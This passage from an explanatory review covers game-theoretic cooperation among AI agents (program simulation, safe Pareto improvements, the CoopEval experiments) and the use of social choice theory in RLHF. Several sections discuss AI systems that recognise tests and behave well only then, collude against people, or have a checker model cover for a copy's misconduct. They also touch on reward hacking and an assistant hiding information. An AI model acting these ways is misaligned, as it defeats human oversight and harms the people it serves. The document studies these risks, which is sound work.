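A causal thirder weighs *x*/3 against 2/3 and gets the right answer. An evidential halfer also gets it right. It treats its choice as evidence that it will do the same at the other awakening, so it counts both accidents with a bad driver and weighs *x*/2 against 1. A causal halfer counts only one of the two accidents and is too reckless. An evidential thirder counts the second accident twice, once in its belief and once in its decision, and is too cautious.

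Good decisions therefore aren't evidence for either 1/2 or 1/3, since each leads to them when paired with the right decision theory. Conitzer and Oesterheld call this pairing a first approximation, because each decision theory has several versions and some of them give bad results. The lesson is still useful to engineers, because one team choosing how an agent forms beliefs and another choosing how it makes decisions could each make a defensible choice and together produce a car that crashes too often.

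### Simulating a partner before trusting it

Uncertainty about being a copy can support cooperation in the trust game. Suppose player 1 can give player 2 $10, which the experimenter triples. Player 1 first simulates player 2 once, and gives the money only if the simulated player returns at least $12. Player 2, an AI, finds itself holding $30 and can't tell whether it is real or the simulation, so suppose it gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If it is real, returning $12 costs it $12. If it is the simulation, returning $12 gets its real counterpart $30, and the counterpart keeps $18 after also returning $12. Player 2 therefore does better on average by returning the $12, even if it is entirely selfish.

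In reality player 1 would have to decide whether a simulation is worth its cost. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses this decision with a story about Alice, who has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest. A company called Bobble offers an AI to manage them. If the AI is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have told it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice expects this, so she turns down the offer.

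Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it and see whether it will cheat. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would stop paying for simulations, and Bobble would then cheat. In the new equilibrium, Bobble therefore cheats 7% of the time, while Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly.

Each player's probability leaves the other indifferent between their two options. When Bobble cheats 7% of the time, a simulation saves Alice an average of $7,000 (7% of $100,000), which is exactly what it costs. When Alice trusts blindly one time in six, cheating earns Bobble an average of $25,000 (a sixth of $150,000), the same as being honest. Compared with walking away, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000.

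If simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time. If it cost more than $20,000, Alice would do better to walk away. The old equilibrium also still exists when simulation costs money, because if Alice expects Bobble to cheat nearly always, she walks away without paying to simulate.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this works more generally. Roughly, if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, then simulation that takes few enough resources creates an equilibrium better for both players than any they had before. Outside such games, simulation can do harm. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, it never helps the player being simulated. In another example, two people could start a business together, and one would protect her share of the profit with a password. If her partner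 could easily simulate her, he would learn the password and steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to join, so neither of them gets any profit.

These results assume that a simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers AIs that can make random choices nobody can predict. In its example, Alice and a robot's owner each gain 20 if she trusts the robot and it cooperates, but she loses 100 if it defects. If she learns from a simulation that the robot defects 10% of the time, she still expects to gain 8 by trusting it, so its owner can have it cheat sometimes without losing her trust. If she can also trust it partially, gaining 10 or losing 25, she has a better option when the robot defects more often. At 15% defection, full trust earns her 2 on average and partial trust 4.75.

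Kovařík and colleagues list several serious practical difficulties. The owner could supply fake code or change the code afterwards, and sharing real code may expose trade secrets. The method also fails if the AI can tell a simulation from reality, which becomes more likely as AI agents grow more capable. Alignment researchers face the same problem when they test a model before release, because a model that recognises the test could behave well only during the test.

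### Instructions that leave nobody worse off

When players can read each other's code or simulate each other, several equilibria often remain, and each player may aim for the one it likes best. One way to address this is a safe Pareto improvement, a set of instructions to delegates, such as AI agents, that leaves no principal worse off than if the delegates had played as usual. This holds however the delegates would have played, so the principals don't need to agree on what the delegates would have done.

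Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants to dare while the other swerves. If they agreed to toss a coin for the better role, each would get an average payoff of 3. But if each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects a payoff of 5 from daring and will refuse the coin toss.

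In their version, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so nobody expects a concession. The two principals now sign a binding agreement. Their delegates will choose "dare" or "swerve" as before, but only as words on paper, and the principals will then act as follows:

| Delegates' words (player 1, player 2) | Usual payoffs | New payoffs | What the principals do |
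|---|---|---|---|
| dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 3 |
| swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 5 |
| swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | player 2 concedes, player 1 pays 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choice is best against any given opponent, so the delegates should play the new game as they would have played the old one. Whatever they choose, neither principal loses and at least one gains. A player who was sure of getting 5 still gets 5, so has no reason to refuse.

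That "should" rests on an assumption, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld state explicitly in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. This is reasonable for agents that calculate expected payoffs perfectly, but real delegates may be different. A language model might dare more often because a crash now means a loss of 2 instead of 9. If two delegates that would both have swerved now both dare, each principal gets −2 instead of 3, so the improvement wasn't safe.

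Related papers extend the idea. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs that can read each other's code "renegotiate" by switching to an outcome that is better for both when their default choices would lead to a wasteful clash. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who decides which game others will play. That person usually has to predict how the players would act, for example to judge whether Alice and Bob would do better playing Chicken or receiving $5 each. A safe improvement is a change they can tell is better without such a prediction. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on randomly generated games and found that letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common. Random games may not resemble real disputes, though, and all the methods require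 enforceable commitments.

### CoopEval: language models in social dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moved from theory to experiment by comparing ways of getting language models to cooperate. Emanuel Tewolde and Conitzer, both at FOCAL, worked on it with researchers in Toronto and elsewhere. They tested six models, which were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. The team ran every combination of players three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

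Each model played the plain games and then versions with an added mechanism:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, so a game lasts five rounds on average, and they see what happened in the last three.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see a new partner's record. A fuller version also includes the records of that partner's earlier partners.
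- **Mediation.** Players may hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what they do. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives 2 each, mutual defection gives 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator earns only 1, and cooperating is best whatever the other does.

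The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can in theory support full cooperation between selfish players, though the result is slightly weaker for the simpler kind of reputation. In practice the mechanisms differed greatly. In the following table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 when everybody cooperates. The last column gives the results of a calculation in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less.

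| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |

These scores measure payoffs, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean the models cooperated 80% of the time. A single model can score above 1 if others pay it under a contract, as Gemini without reasoning did.

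Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The researchers had told each model to maximise its own points, and defection is the correct way to do that in most of these games. The result shows that the models understood the task, not that they would betray a partner under ordinary instructions. The scores with mechanisms are more informative, because a selfish player then has to recognise that cooperating can earn it more points. The models often gave this reason for their choices.

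The most surprising result is that the models cooperated less when they had more information about a partner's reputation. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly. Defection could also be easier to get away with when partners keep changing.

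Contracts did best partly because if any model designed a sensible one, the others usually voted for it and accepted it. Mediation did worse at first because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, but it caught up once selection had removed the weaker players. The selection calculation reuses the payoffs from the original matches, so it doesn't show how models would behave if their makers trained them under such pressure.

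Three runs of each combination are too few to say much about any particular pairing, although the averages rest on many more games. Newer models released since the study might use reputation better or find ways to exploit a badly written contract. The ranking of the mechanisms is best taken as a result about these six models in small games with fixed rules and unbreakable contracts.

### Cooperation without moral judgement

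Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic" because it is meant to work even among purely selfish agents. In 2015 Conitzer's team had almost the opposite aim of building rights, promises and motives into AI systems. The ethical procedure of 2008 gave player 2 in the trust game a wish to repay, whereas simulation and contracts leave player 2 selfish but change which action best serves its interests.

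A good argument for the newer approach is that using a prompt or further training to make a model more cooperative helps only if the people who deploy it choose to do so, and an owner who wants an advantage can choose not to. Kind agents may also lose to ruthless ones. In the plain games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time and scored below zero, and selection then drove out the more cooperative models. Claude did worse than average under contracts, which Tewolde and colleagues attribute partly to its sometimes being "overly nice".

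But a mechanism protects only the players. For example, two hospitals' AI agents could agree to a contract for sharing donor kidneys that benefits both hospitals but gives neither agent a reason to treat patients fairly. A patient with nothing to offer the hospitals needs somebody to care about fairness for its own sake, which the Duke team was trying to model. Mechanisms also don't guarantee that the players will cooperate. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism in the study, so something else has to lead the agents to the better equilibrium.

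The two approaches can therefore complement each other, and Conitzer has kept working on both. The newer one addresses a problem closer to alignment research. Tewolde and colleagues present their study as a response to a safety concern about capable agents with conflicting goals, and the AI Safety Fund supports the Toronto researchers. By design, the experiment does not address what the agents ought to want, the moral question that the machine ethics projects began with in 2015.

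### When cooperation is the danger

The main objection to this research, which Conitzer and Oesterheld themselves acknowledged, is that cooperating AI agents may collude at other people's expense. Program equilibrium could make a cartel easier to run. If two shops' pricing programs could read each other's code, the copy program would keep prices high without the owners communicating. Tewolde and colleagues also name collusion as a risk of their work and recommend using it with caution.

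Collusion could also weaken human control over AI. A company might use one copy of a model to check the work of another. The checker might follow the evidential argument for cooperating with a copy and overlook the other's misconduct, expecting the other to do the same for it.

CoopEval gives some support to the reply that the same research can help people prevent cooperation. The models cooperated much less when their partners kept changing, so an overseer who feared collusion could regularly change which agents work together. The reply is fair, but most of FOCAL's papers are about how to create cooperation, and a method for creating it doesn't necessarily help to prevent it.

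A defender could add that contracts and mediators, the two most successful mechanisms in CoopEval, are easy to see and to forbid. A contract needs someone to enforce it, and courts can refuse to enforce one that fixes prices. A mediator has to publish its plan. This reassurance doesn't extend to repetition, which needs neither a court nor a published plan and supported almost complete cooperation once selection had removed the weaker players.

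Simulation may be more useful to a regulator. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe an exchange where trading agents can profit from a strategy that damages the whole market and is hard to detect. The regulator runs copies of the agents in a simulated exchange, where it can easily spot the strategy, and fines the owners of any agents that use it real money. Suppose the strategy earns $1 million, the fine is $20 million, and an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in the simulation. Using the strategy earns $0.9 million on average but brings an average of $2 million in fines, so the agent does better to avoid it. The regulator would need access to every agent's code and a simulated exchange that the agents can't tell from the real one.

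## Social choice applied to training from human feedback, 2023 to 2026

The Duke team's 2015 proposal named game theory and social choice as its tools. Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon later developed game theory for AI agents. Social choice entered alignment research directly in late 2023, when several groups pointed out that the usual way of training language models on people's judgements amounts to an election under a voting rule that nobody had chosen.

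### How a reward model settles disagreements

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that its scores predict people's choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Paul Christiano, who held one of the 2015 alignment grants, was the lead author of an influential 2017 paper on the method.

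Reward models normally rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the Duke team had used to rank kidney patients. A reward model's scores are the logarithms of Bradley-Terry scores, so its predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split, and if one is higher by 1, it predicts that 73% of people will prefer that answer. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as random variation around one shared scale of quality, even when two groups firmly disagree.

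Suppose 100 people rank three answers to a moral question. Answer A gives a firm recommendation, B sets out both sides, and C is a clumsier version of B. Fifty-five people rank them A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers answer A to each of the others, but B wins under the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last.

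| Answer | Borda points | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 55% | 0.99 |
| B | 145 | 72.5% | 1.52 |
| C | 45 | 22.5% | 0 |

The last column shows the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these people's choices, with C set to 0. These scores also rank B first, and they predict that only 37% of people prefer A to B, when 55% do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this happens generally. When the scores fit the comparisons as well as possible, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores follow the Borda order. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In practice, these conditions hold only roughly.

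There is a case for B as the winner, since nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank A last. The Borda count favours widely acceptable answers, although critics complain that this rewards blandness. C's effect on the result is harder to defend. Without C, A beats B by 55 to 45, so adding a clumsy paraphrase that nobody puts first changes the winner. Voting theorists call B and C clones because they are next to each other in everyone's ranking. Language models often produce paraphrases, and the number of versions of each answer in the training data may be accidental.

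Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and his co-authors imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer American students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80 customers each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 each gain 20, mentioning it brings a net benefit of 320 units, but 80 of the 100 customers still prefer the answer that leaves it out. The researchers proved that no method using only comparisons can always find the answer with the highest average benefit.

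They also tested a partial remedy on real data, in which people had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help, a standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Their alternative model predicts a range of scores for each answer. They judged each answer by the bottom of its range, so that an answer that is bad by either standard does poorly. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. They tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

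### The Berkeley workshop and the 2024 position paper

In December 2023, the month that proof appeared, researchers met in Berkeley for a workshop on Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety. Open Philanthropy, which had added money to the 2015 grant round, paid for it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, also supported it. The discussions led to a position paper by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna.

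Its 12 authors came from fields that had rarely worked together. Conitzer and Emanuel Tewolde were at FOCAL, and Russell and Rachel Freedman were at the Berkeley centre. Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit are philosophers who study voting, and William Zwicker is a mathematician. Nathan Lambert worked at the Allen Institute for AI and Hailey Schoelkopf at EleutherAI, both of which build open language models. The group argued that developers who combine people's feedback should learn from social choice theory, which has studied such problems since the 1950s. They expected this to bring fairer systems, fewer blind spots and wider public acceptance.

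They first consider who should give feedback. Researchers had mostly recruited people through online labour platforms, as the Duke team did for its kidney survey. Conitzer and colleagues start instead with the stakeholders, everyone a system will affect. Developers can't ask them all, but they could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect or appoint others to judge for them. In *Representative Social Choice*, written at Russell's centre, Qiu (2024) calculated how many judgements such a sample needs. The number grows with the variety of policies the system could adopt, and halving the permitted error requires roughly four times as many judgements. The calculation assumes random sampling from the whole population, which online platforms do not provide.

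Feedback should take a form that is natural for people to give, informative about their values and usable in training. Free comments meet the first two criteria but were hard to use with the training methods of the time, while sorting answers alphabetically would be easy and usable but uninformative about people's values. The group suggests letting people choose between comparisons, ratings, written comments and other forms, and using a language model to translate them all into ratings.

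They propose several methods for combining the feedback. In the simplest, a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines the jurors' rankings into a single ranking before anyone trains the reward model. In the example above, the developer would have to decide whether A or B should win, and could publish and defend the rule.

A more ambitious method trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer can then simulate a representative population and combine its ratings. Each time somebody asks a question, the system could even draft several answers, have the simulated population vote on them, and return the winner. The Duke team had suggested much the same for moral decisions in its 2017 paper. The vote depends on accurate predictions, though, and the kidney experiments showed how unreliable those can be in hard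 cases.

In their 2024 paper, Conitzer and colleagues also cite the Padova team's work, a 2016 paper by Rossi and Joshua Greene, when they suggest that the voters could be ethical principles instead of people. Annotators would say how well each answer satisfies each principle on a fixed list, and the system would learn to rate answers by each principle and to combine the ratings. Rossi's team had worried that a principle treated as just another voter could be outvoted, and the 2024 paper doesn't resolve that problem.

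The paper also doesn't recommend one voting rule. It suggests that developers should first decide which properties matter for their purpose, and that resistance to clones is likely to be important for chatbots. It also considers building separate systems for groups that disagree deeply, but those systems might then come into conflict with each other, which is the problem FOCAL was set up to study.

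### From the Duke kidney project to Russell's group

Rachel Freedman, the lead author of the kidney study, connects the two groups. Duke Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)* lists her as an undergraduate on Conitzer's team, and she presented a poster on the kidney algorithm in April 2018. By 2020 she was working with researchers at Berkeley on how machines can learn what people want.

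Freedman's later subjects resemble those studied at Duke. In 2021 she, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied what goes wrong when a machine misidentifies the options a person was choosing between. In 2023 she worked with Russell and others on how a system should choose which of several people to ask for feedback. The Duke group has since examined which questions to ask a single person. Freedman also co-wrote a large 2023 survey of open problems with RLHF.

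Her career shows how a student can carry a research question from machine ethics into alignment, but it isn't clear that she brought Conitzer and Russell together. Both had held grants from the same 2015 round, and Conitzer was already discussing Russell's work in print in 2019. The three might have ended up at the same workshop anyway, since interest in the subject was rising quickly.

Conitzer kept working with Russell's group after the position paper. One of the group's main ideas is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. Freedman, Russell and others had presented a paper on the idea at a 2020 workshop on cooperative AI.

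In late 2024 Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, working with Scott Emmons and Russell, proved that a helpful assistant in such a game would sometimes hide information from the person it serves. Suppose a traveller always books the cheaper of two hotels when she sees the prices. An assistant could hide the prices once to learn from her choice whether she prefers a quiet hotel or a central one. This reason for hiding them disappears if she can tell it her preference. The assistant in the proof shares her goals completely, so the result does not cover machines that deceive people for ends of their own, but it does suggest that good goals are not enough to make a machine transparent.

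### Tests that a reward model should pass

Other researchers were already proving theorems about the problem. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, had begun in September 2023, three months before the workshop. Their team included Ariel Procaccia, who had edited a handbook of computational social choice with Conitzer and others. They borrowed a method from voting theory, which is to write down properties that any reasonable rule should have, called axioms, and check whether a given rule has them. They chose two:

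- **Pareto optimality.** If everyone prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it should do so.

Every standard voting rule satisfies the first axiom, and so does a reward model that can score each answer independently of the others. Real reward models can't score answers this way, because they also have to score answers outside their training data. Ge and colleagues studied linear reward models, which score each answer as a weighted sum of its features. They proved that training one in the usual way can violate both axioms.

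A simplified version of their construction shows how unanimity can fail. Suppose answers have two features, detail and clarity. Two thirds of annotators like detail and like clarity twice as much. The other third dislike detail and don't care about clarity.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Majority's ranking | Minority's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1st | 4th |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2nd | 3rd |
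| C | 0 | 0 | 4th | 2nd |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | 3rd | 1st |

Everyone prefers D to C, the majority because D is clearer and the minority because it has less detail. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the comparisons gives detail a weight of about 0.33 and clarity about 0.21, so D scores slightly lower than C. The weights depend mostly on the large differences that people dispute rather than the small one they agree on.

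C and D are almost identical, so this mistake does very little harm. The general proof also uses pairs that are very close together. It shows that linear reward models are not guaranteed to respect unanimity, but not that they often reverse a strong preference that everyone shares.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It starts from the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. It then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that a linear model could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. The team stressed that its results are theoretical and that it was not trying to outperform existing training methods. Using the rule requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, and developers can only estimate this when each person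 judges a few pairs.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) showed that violations remain possible when the reward model is a much richer formula or a simple neural network of limited size. The paper found a remedy in the data. Under suitable assumptions, a linear model respects unanimity if the comparisons are spread evenly over all the ways in which answers can differ and the differences are equally large, though it can still contradict the majority. No real data set is that even, but developers have some control over which answers they ask people to compare.

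Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and honesty as the voters, an idea that Conitzer and colleagues had also discussed. This makes unanimity a more practical test than it is with thousands of annotators, who will rarely all agree. One answer may well be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, tested a different remedy on real preferences. Their training method penalises a linear model for each unanimous or majority preference it contradicts. On a data set recording each annotator's choices, the model had about 16% fewer violations than one trained in the standard way.

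Some of this research started before the position paper. Ge and colleagues cite the paper as conceptual support, and the two 2026 papers cite it as part of the case for applying social choice to alignment. Siththaranjan and his co-authors cite a 2005 paper by Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm as an early link between preference learning and voting rules.

### What exists by 2026, and what developers use

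*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, June 2026) surveys the field. It cites both the position paper and the Duke team's 2017 paper among the works that treat alignment as a problem of social choice.

In 2025, Procaccia and others published a fix for the clone problem. It weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so five near-identical paraphrases share roughly the weight of one answer. The method depends on a good measure of how similar two answers are, which someone has to choose.

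Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a language model using comparisons between answers, without giving each answer a single score. The aim is for people to prefer the model's answers at least half the time on average, whichever other model it is compared with. In the example with 55 and 45 people, it would always give answer A, which most people prefer to either of the others. Suppose instead that three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so for every answer there is another that most people prefer. Nash learning would then give each answer a third of the time.

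Nash learning also has a better guarantee than standard reward learning about people's average benefit. The guarantee limits how far a method can fall short of the best average benefit that any policy could achieve. When people nearly always choose the answer they like better, the worst case for standard reward learning is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning. Nash learning's guarantee is essentially the best that any method can offer if each person makes one anonymous comparison. But the worst case may be rare, and the result doesn't show that ordinary users would notice a difference.

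Other researchers train several reward models, one for each broad group of opinions, and let the user choose between them or see answers based on each. Personal models, one for each user, go further but may reinforce what people already believe.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent systems collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Under the same ideal conditions, this produces the Copeland rule rather than Borda, so A would win the example instead of B. The Borda result better describes training that uses every individual judgement.

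The teams that take a majority vote do so because they regard the minority's judgements as noise, so they use a voting rule without having chosen it as one. The survey names no developer that selected a rule for a released model because of the properties theorists have studied. Conitzer and colleagues mention other ways that companies have sought public input. Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had contributed to, and OpenAI gave grants for experiments with "democratic inputs". These projects deal more with whom to ask than with how to combine the answers.

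### Impossible elections and dishonest voters

One reason to doubt that any voting rule is good enough is a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. It shows that, with three or more options, the only method of combining rankings that can meet four reasonable conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always decide. The method must work for any set of rankings, produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimity, and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Qiu proved similar results for systems that learn from a sample of people.

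The usual response is to drop the last condition. The Borda count violates it, since the order of A and B in the example depends on whether C is available. Dropping the condition leaves many workable rules, but they often disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules each choose a different winner. Choosing a rule is therefore a value judgement that mathematics can't settle. Developers who don't choose one deliberately still make that judgement, because RLHF already combines people's preferences in some way.

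Voting on reasons, like voting on answers, can produce inconsistent results. Suppose three evaluators agree that a chatbot should give an answer if, and only if, it is both safe and helpful. The first thinks the answer is safe but unhelpful, the second thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and the third thinks it is both safe and helpful. A majority finds the answer safe and a majority finds it helpful, but a majority also thinks the chatbot should not give it. A common solution is to pick the consistent set of judgments closest to what people said.

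People may also lie about their preferences. In the Borda example, 36 of the 55 people who prefer A could pretend to rank C above B. B would fall from 145 points to 109, and A would win with 110. Every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards this kind of dishonesty, but some forms of feedback are safer. Suppose three people rate an answer, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the system takes the average, the first person can lower it from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If it takes the median, the result is 6 either way, and nobody can move it closer to their own rating by lying.

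The danger is probably small when annotators are paid strangers with no stake in the result. It would grow if developers followed the advice to ask stakeholders, since political groups or companies might organise to influence how a popular chatbot answers. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't rely on people not knowing the rule or each other's answers.

### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

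A fair voting rule is of limited use if the votes don't express what people value. The Duke experiments found that people often change their answers to hard moral cases, and would sometimes rather flip a coin than make a choice a survey forces on them. The position paper cites the work on indecision and raises the question of whether designers should correct for such effects. It warns that a correction might remove real information, and that a company could misuse it to get rid of inconvenient opinions.

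Asking each person for more than one comparison would help with part of the problem. A single comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from a sharply divided one, because both split evenly. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart. A developer could then favour an answer that everybody finds acceptable over one that half the population loves and the other half hates. But these results assume that each person has settled preferences, and the Duke data cast doubt on that for the hardest questions.

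Asking people about principles instead of individual answers may produce more considered judgements, and it lets others criticise their reasons. But a majority can also endorse an unjust principle, so this does not solve the Duke team's earlier problem of errors that nearly everyone shares.

Social choice also largely fails to address the control problem. Even if a reward model combined everyone's judgements perfectly, a language model trained on it might still learn to exploit its errors, like the boat-racing agent that circled for points instead of finishing the race. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model with good properties need not produce a system that has them. Strong training can magnify a small error in the scores and make a system repeat the majority's favourite answers until other views almost disappear.
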